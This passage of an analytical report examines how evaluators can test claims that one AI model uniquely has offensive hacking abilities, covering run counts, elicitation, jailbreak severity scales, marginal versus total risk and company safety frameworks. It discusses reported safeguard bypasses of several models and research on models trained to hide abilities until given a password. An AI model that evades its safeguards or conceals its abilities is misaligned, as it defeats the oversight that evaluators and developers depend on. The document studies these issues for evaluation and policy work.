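For more than about 30 runs, 3 ÷ n gives nearly the same answer.

Published tests often stop far short of these numbers. When the AI Security Institute called Mythos Preview the first model to complete "The Last Ones", Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had each had ten runs with the full budget. Either could still have had a true completion rate of 26%, not far below the 30% that Mythos Preview achieved. Several older models had only five full-budget runs, which leaves 45% possible. The eight failures on the SCONE-bench contract leave 31%. (The institute's count of completed steps is better evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead of Opus 4.6.)

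The number of runs needed also depends on how often the supposedly unique model succeeds. If Mythos Preview finds the OpenBSD flaw about once in a thousand runs, ten failures by a rival are very weak evidence, because Mythos Preview would also fail ten times in a row about 99% of the time. The rival would have to fail 2,995 times in a row before its highest plausible success rate fell below one in a thousand. Anthropic's thousand runs cost just under $20,000, so 2,995 runs at the same price would cost about $60,000.

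Sixty runs at one flaw estimate how often the model finds that flaw, while one run at each of 60 flaws estimates how often it finds flaws of that kind, assuming that the 60 are typical. Ten runs at each of six flaws would estimate the broader rate much less precisely than one run at each of 60, because a model that fails once at a very hard flaw will probably keep failing at it. In a report on benchmark statistics, CAISI used 22 models to try out a method that estimates the difficulty of individual tasks and the uncertainty in a model's score.

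### Why one success outweighs many failures

A single sound reproduction refutes the claim that only one model can do a task. The reproduction is sound if a rival model does the task described in the claim without extra hints or human help, hasn't learned the answer from its training data, and has its result verified. AISLE's first test of the OpenBSD flaw refutes a claim that only Mythos Preview can recognise the flaw in isolated code. It doesn't refute a claim about unaided search, because the models received the vulnerable function and a hint.

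No number of failed reproductions can prove that a model is unique, because a success rate estimated from those failures applies only to the set-up the tester used. Opus 4.6 never found the OpenBSD flaw in Semgrep's whole-file test but found it every time in Vidoc's test. Another fifty runs with Semgrep's set-up would have given a more precise estimate of the model's success rate with that set-up only.

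Testers have also underestimated models. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have drawn out previously hidden abilities, sometimes long after a model's release. Its experiments use models trained to hide an ability until someone enters a password, so the researchers know the ability is there and can check whether a method finds it. Before relying on a rival model's failures, a tester could similarly confirm that the set-up lets the rival solve tasks it is known to be able to solve.

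A model's failure is better evidence when the people testing it tried hard to make it succeed. If OpenAI's own engineers spent a month on a public challenge and GPT-5.5 still failed, that would be more convincing than the same failure in a test run by Anthropic. Even then, the evaluator should date the conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum suggests treating assessment results as valid for a limited time, because prompting methods and tools often improve quickly after a model's release.

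### What the official guidance covers

Most official guidance concerns elicitation, or getting a model to perform as well as it can after training. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends a suitable baseline, a pilot study and a record of which methods worked and which failed. It cites research in which elicitation methods improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have. A tester who elicited one model thoroughly and its rival carelessly could therefore create a very large false gap between them. But the institute wrote the protocol to avoid underestimating a model's dangers, and its post does not discuss comparisons with rival models.

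METR's assessments have a similar purpose. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR asked whether the model, or further development along the same lines, could pose certain catastrophic risks. Answering that question doesn't require a comparison with a competitor's model. METR relied partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation and the model's expected abilities. A test of uniqueness would need similar information from at least two competing companies.

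NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces CAISI's January 2026 draft guidelines for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The International Network's later document builds on that draft. It advises evaluators to consider human or AI baselines as comparators, depending on the purpose of the test, and to record whether safeguards were on. But it does not cover safeguard testing, studies of human uplift or the interpretation of results, and it refers readers elsewhere for the problems specific to testing models that use tools over many steps. A test of whether one model has a unique hacking ability may involve all of these.

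The Frontier Model Forum comes closest to requiring a counterfactual baseline. Its cyber report recommends testing whether a model performs certain tasks, such as discovering a zero-day exploit, "significantly better than other available baseline resources". It also warns that outsiders can't easily compare developers' results because their elicitation methods differ so much. However, the report lets the tester choose the baseline resources and doesn't say whether a rival model's safeguards should be off. The forum also gives advice on comparing new models with earlier ones, but developers use it to show that a new model is no more dangerous than one already judged safe, which is nearly the opposite of a uniqueness test's aim.

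The same Frontier Model Forum report quotes six companies' cyber thresholds as of January 2026. Only Amazon's explicitly mentions alternatives to the model, by requiring material uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools". By that standard, the Fable 5 bypass that Amazon's researchers reported in June would matter only if it gave users more help than GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7 did.

Government testers have sometimes run comparisons while warning readers not to rely on them. In their report on testing OpenAI's o1 model, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) wrote that they had included other systems only to help with scientific interpretation. None of this guidance appears to specify how many times a rival model must fail before an evaluator can claim that only one model has an ability.

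### Access, permission, cost and disclosure

The biggest obstacle is getting access to rivals' models without their safeguards. Lee and Brumley couldn't run Mythos Preview themselves, and a company can't expect its competitors to hand over unrestricted versions. Government institutes are in the best position to run this test, since CAISI has already tested several closed American models with their system-level safeguards off.

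Without such access, a neutral organisation could write the tasks, publish a fingerprint of them and send them to every developer on the same day. Each developer would run its own unrestricted model and return complete transcripts. Anthropic's results reached ExploitBench in roughly this way, except that here every company would take part. The organisation could use each task only once, because the developers would have seen it. It would also have to trust them not to leave out failed runs. If a developer refuses to take part, the evaluator can test that developer's public model and report the range of possible scores.

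Evaluators should also get written permission and a fixed level of access from the provider before they start. Requests for exploits may violate the provider's terms of use even when the tester owns the target system, and the provider may suspend the account. It may also tighten safeguards partway through the test, as OpenAI does for accounts it considers high-risk, so that later runs are not comparable with earlier ones. Evaluators can avoid these problems with open-weight models by running them on their own hardware.

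Computing costs are often manageable. The invented crossed design needs 900 runs on flawed code and 300 on repaired functions, which would cost about $12,000 at the AI Security Institute's average of about $10 for an attempt with a 50-million-token limit. Finding the tasks would probably cost much more. If the final test uses 60 flaws and these are 20–30% of the total, the International Network's rule of thumb, the evaluator needs 200 to 300 unpublished flaws, each with a verified answer. A smaller tuning set may be enough. An evaluator with little money could drop the hints and the runs with safeguards on. Comparing P and Q without safeguards on the whole codebase takes only 120 runs and is enough to answer the main question about ability.

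Unpatched flaws are also difficult to use because testers who find one should report it to the software's maintainers, and once the maintainers publish a fix, the flaw is no longer secret. Delaying the report would leave users exposed. Sending the vulnerable code to a rival's model also puts it on another company's servers, perhaps with a hint about what is wrong. For most outside evaluators, the best compromise is probably to use flaws that have just been fixed and are too recent to be in any tested model's training data. They would have to run all the models within a few weeks, before a new release makes the comparison out of date.

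## If other models can do the same, does the risk still count?

Suppose a careful test finds that GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 can do everything a bypassed Fable 5 did. One official may conclude that there is no reason to restrict Fable 5, and another that all three models are dangerous. Both can accept the test, because they are asking about different risks. Marginal risk is what one model adds to the harm people can already do with everything else available. Total risk is what all the available models together add to the harm people could do without any of them. If H is the expected harm per year,

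marginal risk of a model = H(all models) − H(all models except this one)

total risk = H(all models) − H(no models)

In an invented example, attackers cause 20 units of harm a year without AI and 100 units with access to any one of three equally able models. The total risk from the models is 80 units, but the marginal risk of each is 100 − 100 = 0, because an attacker who loses one model uses another. Restricting all three at once might prevent 80 units of harm, but an official who considers the models one at a time would never find a reason to restrict any of them.

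Restricting all three may be impossible if one is open-weight, and then a high total risk is mainly a reason to repair software faster. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that sells cybersecurity services, takes roughly this view. It describes offensive AI abilities as available globally and calls for a binding timetable for critical infrastructure to prepare. The security professionals who signed the open letter about Fable 5 also started from the fact that many models can hack, and concluded that the government should lift its controls, which a government could do while also setting such a timetable.

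Real models are only partial substitutes for one another. Going by the ExploitGym results, someone who already had Mythos Preview could exploit another 29 flaws with GPT-5.5, an increase of 18%, even though GPT-5.5 is the weaker model. Someone who already had GPT-5.5 could exploit another 66 with Mythos Preview, an increase of 55%. The marginal risk of a model therefore depends on which models were already available.

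### A severity scale for bypasses

On 30 June 2026, when the export controls ended, Anthropic announced a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. It published a fuller version in July and is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Anthropic wrote that before the draft, developers had no agreed standard for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had no agreed standard for deciding when to act.

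The draft scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. Unreliable output lowers the score, because the attacker then has to supply the expertise to sort good answers from bad.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
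- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A published one gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets zero.

The sum determines a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

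Capability gain is a comparison with a counterfactual baseline. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, when by assumption no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the gain is zero, because every scanner already detects it. Anthropic points out that the model does the same thing in both cases and only the baseline differs.

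If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The draft needs this special rule because it adds the scores. Adding makes sense if each axis is roughly logarithmic, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log(gain × breadth × ease × availability) = log gain + log breadth + log ease + log availability

But when the gain is zero, the product is zero no matter how large the other factors are, whereas a sum of ordinary scores could still be high. Without the rule, a useless jailbreak that everyone knew about could get a high score.

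The rule has a serious weakness when testers have used only easy material, as the Amazon researchers did. On Anthropic's account of their results, the capability gain would be zero, and nobody would score the breadth. Evaluators should therefore try a technique on harder tasks before scoring it zero.

Assessors can raise the final level above the calculated one but can't lower it. For example, they might raise it if a narrow jailbreak had produced a new critical flaw in widely used software. This rule stops a developer from arguing a bad score down afterwards, but the developer can still choose generous comparators when scoring the capability gain.

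### The later version, and an invented bypass

The Frontier Model Forum has since released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls it "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft. Anthropic is a founding member of the forum, but nobody has confirmed what part it played. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

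The new version has the same four axes under slightly different names, each scored from 0 to 3. Capability gain counts most and sets both a floor and a ceiling for the overall rating. A gain of 0 means existing tools do the job just as well, and a gain of 3 means the jailbroken model can attack about as well as a model without safeguards. The forum stresses that a jailbreak with zero gain isn't necessarily harmless, and that developers should handle it through their ordinary policies.

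Suppose a researcher finds a wording that gets a model to search programs for unknown flaws. The model then finds nearly as many flaws as its unrestricted version, and far more than any rival model. The wording works on many programs, but it doesn't unlock exploit development or anything else, and a skilled user has to steer the model through several exchanges. The researcher needed a very large computing budget to find the wording, and told only the developer. The table shows the scores for this bypass when the researcher reports it, after someone posts it online, and after a free open-weight model can find the same flaws.

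| Axis | When reported | After the wording is public | After a free model catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Capability scope | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of deployment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The scores of 1 and 2 are matters of judgement. In the last column, the bypass drops to the lowest score, although it is public and works as well as before. That score makes sense for a developer deciding which jailbreak to fix first. But the total risk is highest in this column, because anyone can now find these flaws without a bypass. A government that watched only severity ratings would conclude that the problem had gone away when in fact it could no longer be contained.

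### Criticism of the scale

The most detailed criticism compares the draft with CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 severity score for software vulnerabilities. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* welcomes the draft but warns that CVSS measures severity "in a vacuum", without accounting for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system matters. For this reason, the US cybersecurity agency CISA no longer bases federal repair deadlines on CVSS. The essay argues that a jailbreak score should depend on what the model can reach, because a jailbroken customer-service chatbot is far less dangerous than a jailbroken model that controls a company's servers.

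This is a good point about attackers who hijack somebody else's AI system. It matters less for Fable 5, where the worry was that attackers would use their own accounts and tools. The model can then reach whatever the attacker connects it to.

The essay also objects that the companies being scored would own the scoring system. It suggests OWASP, the software-security organisation, as a better owner, since OWASP is developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities called AIVSS. The essay's author discloses being a founding member of that project. The objection still seems right, and ownership matters most when scoring capability gain. An outsider can check whether a technique is public, but to score its capability gain someone has to decide which tools count as available and test them.

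Moving the scale from Anthropic to the Frontier Model Forum broadens its ownership but only partly answers the objection, because the Forum's members are also AI developers.

### Where company safety frameworks put the baseline

Long before the Fable 5 dispute, AI companies had to decide whether their safety rules should depend on what rivals were doing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published frameworks for severe risks. Under such a framework, a company can take rivals into account when it decides whether a model is dangerous or, later, how strong the safeguards must be.

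OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe abilities and don't depend on what rivals release. GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" rating wouldn't change if a competitor released an equally able model, but the required safeguards might. When OpenAI introduced the current framework in April 2025, it wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to conclude that adjusting didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

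The clause drew immediate criticism, as Fortune (2025) reported. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks because it tests marginal risk. Once a rival has released an unprotected model, a second one adds little risk, so OpenAI could meet the condition most easily in the situation that triggers the clause. The promise to stay more protective than the rival gives more security, but because it is relative, one careless company could lower the standard for everyone with a similar clause.

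In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called this framework the foundation of its approach. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting it by August. The clause may not be in the new version.

Anthropic bases Fable 5's limits on vulnerability discovery on what other widely available models can find. It argues that if many models can find a flaw, it is better to let Fable 5 find and fix it too. But Anthropic blocks exploit development and malware regardless of what other models do. It defends the malware ban on the grounds that malware helps attackers far more than defenders.

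| Rule | Compared with | If rivals catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's cyber threshold | Publicly available research and tools | The model may no longer qualify as dangerous |
| OpenAI's cyber thresholds | A fixed description of abilities | The rating stays |
| OpenAI's safeguards for dangerous models | A rival's unprotected release | OpenAI may loosen them |
| Anthropic's limits on finding flaws with Fable 5 | Other widely available models | Anthropic would want to allow more |
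| Anthropic's limits on exploits and malware | No other model | The limits stay |

Meta's February 2025 framework reserved its highest risk level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If that wording is read literally, two equally dangerous models on sale at the same time would both fall outside that level, because neither is unique. The cyber threshold in Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework was enough uplift to cause additional harm on a severe scale, but it didn't specify what the harm was additional to. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy had a clause much like OpenAI's, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. These are older versions, and companies revise such documents often, so later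 ones may differ.

The industry hasn't agreed on whether a risk still counts when other models can do the same. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls this the "baselining challenge" and leaves it open. The answer is starting to have legal consequences because new laws increasingly use companies' safety frameworks to hold them to account, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). If a framework requires safeguards for "significant uplift" without naming a baseline, a company and a regulator could both read it honestly and disagree about whether the company has complied.

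### The case for counting only what a model adds

The practical argument for judging a model by its marginal risk is that restricting one model hurts defenders but barely hinders attackers. In Luta Security's post on the return of Fable 5, Moussouris writes that attackers carried on with GPT-5.5 and other capable models while Fable 5 was unavailable. She compares the controls with the American rules of the 1990s that classed strong encryption as a munition, which led browsers to ship with weak encryption and made it easy for attackers to steal data. She also warns that every American developer now has a reason to make its safeguards oversensitive, to avoid being the next company singled out.

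If attackers can use GPT-5.5 as a good substitute for Fable 5, defenders should be able to as well, so losing Fable 5 shouldn't have hurt defenders much. Moussouris writes that "we should not bench our best players", but if Fable 5 is one of the best players, attackers would also gain something by getting hold of it.

The argument can still hold if defenders find it harder to switch models than attackers do. A hospital or bank may need weeks to approve a new supplier, and it may have built its tools around one model. It will also obey an export rule. A criminal can switch in an afternoon and can use a Chinese open-weight model without anyone's approval. The case for marginal risk therefore depends less on how similar the models are than on how much more freely attackers can switch. This seems plausible for short interruptions like the one in June, but the case is weaker for a restriction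 that lasts a year, because defenders would have time to adapt.

The argument also applies only to abilities that rivals share. It supports lifting restrictions on finding simple flaws, but it gives no reason to sell unrestricted access to Mythos 5 if Anthropic is right that no other model matches it.

### The rising baseline

The main objection is that each release raises the baseline for the next one. Suppose a government restricts a model only if it makes attackers at least 20% more effective than they were with the best model already available. Ten companies in turn release models that each add 15%. Every release passes, and attackers end up

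1.15^10 ≈ 4

times as effective as they were at the start. Nobody ever decided that a fourfold increase was acceptable. The forum's scale has the same property, since a zero in 2028 could cover abilities that would have scored 3 in 2026.

A company can raise the baseline for its own products. Anthropic's comparators for the Fable 5 bypass included Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic itself had put on sale. The comparison was fair because an attacker could buy access to Opus 4.8, but this practice lets a developer use its past releases to excuse later ones.

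One safeguard is to keep a fixed baseline, such as 2021, next to the moving one. It would show the fourfold increase, but not which of the leading models to restrict. A government could instead limit the cumulative increase over, say, two years, and review all the leading models together once they exceed it. This would address total risk, but it would require powers over many companies, including some in other countries. Where open-weight models already have the ability, even those powers wouldn't be enough, and the review would have to concentrate on defence.

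Another objection is that a rival model's failure to refuse may be a fault in that model. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held under its tests, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. If "available elsewhere" includes anything a user can get from the most poorly protected model, the weakest safeguards in the industry determine how seriously everyone treats a bypass.

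A measure of uplift has to count the weakly protected rival, because attackers can use it no matter who is at fault. A regulator deciding what developers should do doesn't have to count it, and can accept that a bypass of Fable 5 gives attackers nothing new while still requiring all developers, including the rival's, to block the behaviour. This objection is weak for the simple flaws in the Amazon report, because spotting them is ordinary defensive work and it isn't obviously wrong for a model to help with that. The objection would be much stronger if the rival had complied with a request to write ransomware.

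### What developers gain from each claim

A developer usually benefits from calling its model unique at launch, since this attracts customers, investors and attention from governments. When a safeguard fails, the developer benefits from arguing that other models can do the same. The Fable 5 dispute gave Anthropic both incentives within a month.

The incentives don't make either claim false. Claiming uniqueness can also hurt a developer. Anthropic gave up revenue by withholding Mythos Preview from general sale, and the claim later made its product an obvious target for the government. But after a bypass, a developer is likely to look harder for rivals that match its model than it would before a launch.

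In the same post, Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model, and that Fable 5 offers "no such unique offensive capabilities" because of its safeguards. These claims are consistent because the first is about the underlying model and the second is about what customers can get from it. Anthropic's finding that other models reproduced the Amazon results contradicts neither claim, because it is about only a few outputs.

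Together, though, the claims commit Anthropic to a great deal. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic said its safeguards made Fable 5's risks "comparable" to those of models already on sale. The more exceptional Mythos 5 is, the better the safeguards must be for this to be true. As a rough approximation,

extra harm from selling Fable 5 = extra harm per day from open access to Mythos 5 × days a serious bypass stays open

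If attackers find one serious bypass a year and Anthropic closes it after three days, Fable 5 causes about 3 ÷ 365, or 0.8%, of the extra harm that selling Mythos 5 openly would cause. If the bypass goes unnoticed for six months, the figure is about 50%. Anthropic expects that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, so its claim of comparable risk depends heavily on how quickly it would notice one. It keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly to help it notice.

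The same reasoning weakens one of Anthropic's complaints about the directive. Anthropic argued that applying the government's standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. That is a fair criticism of a rule against any bypass. But if Mythos 5 is as exceptional as Anthropic says, the government could reasonably demand more from the safeguards on Fable 5 than from those on GPT-5.5, because a complete failure would expose more capability.

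A developer could make its claims easier to trust by committing to a baseline before it knows which claim will suit it. At launch, it could give a government tester a list of tasks that only its unrestricted model can do. If someone later reported a bypass, the tester would remove any tasks that rival models could do by then and check whether the bypass unlocked any of the rest.

Anthropic has taken a smaller step by opening a programme for anyone to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement, can publish once they agree the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Outsiders can therefore test whether a technique works on rival models and dispute the score Anthropic gives it. But the programme doesn't pay researchers,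 and most other developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.
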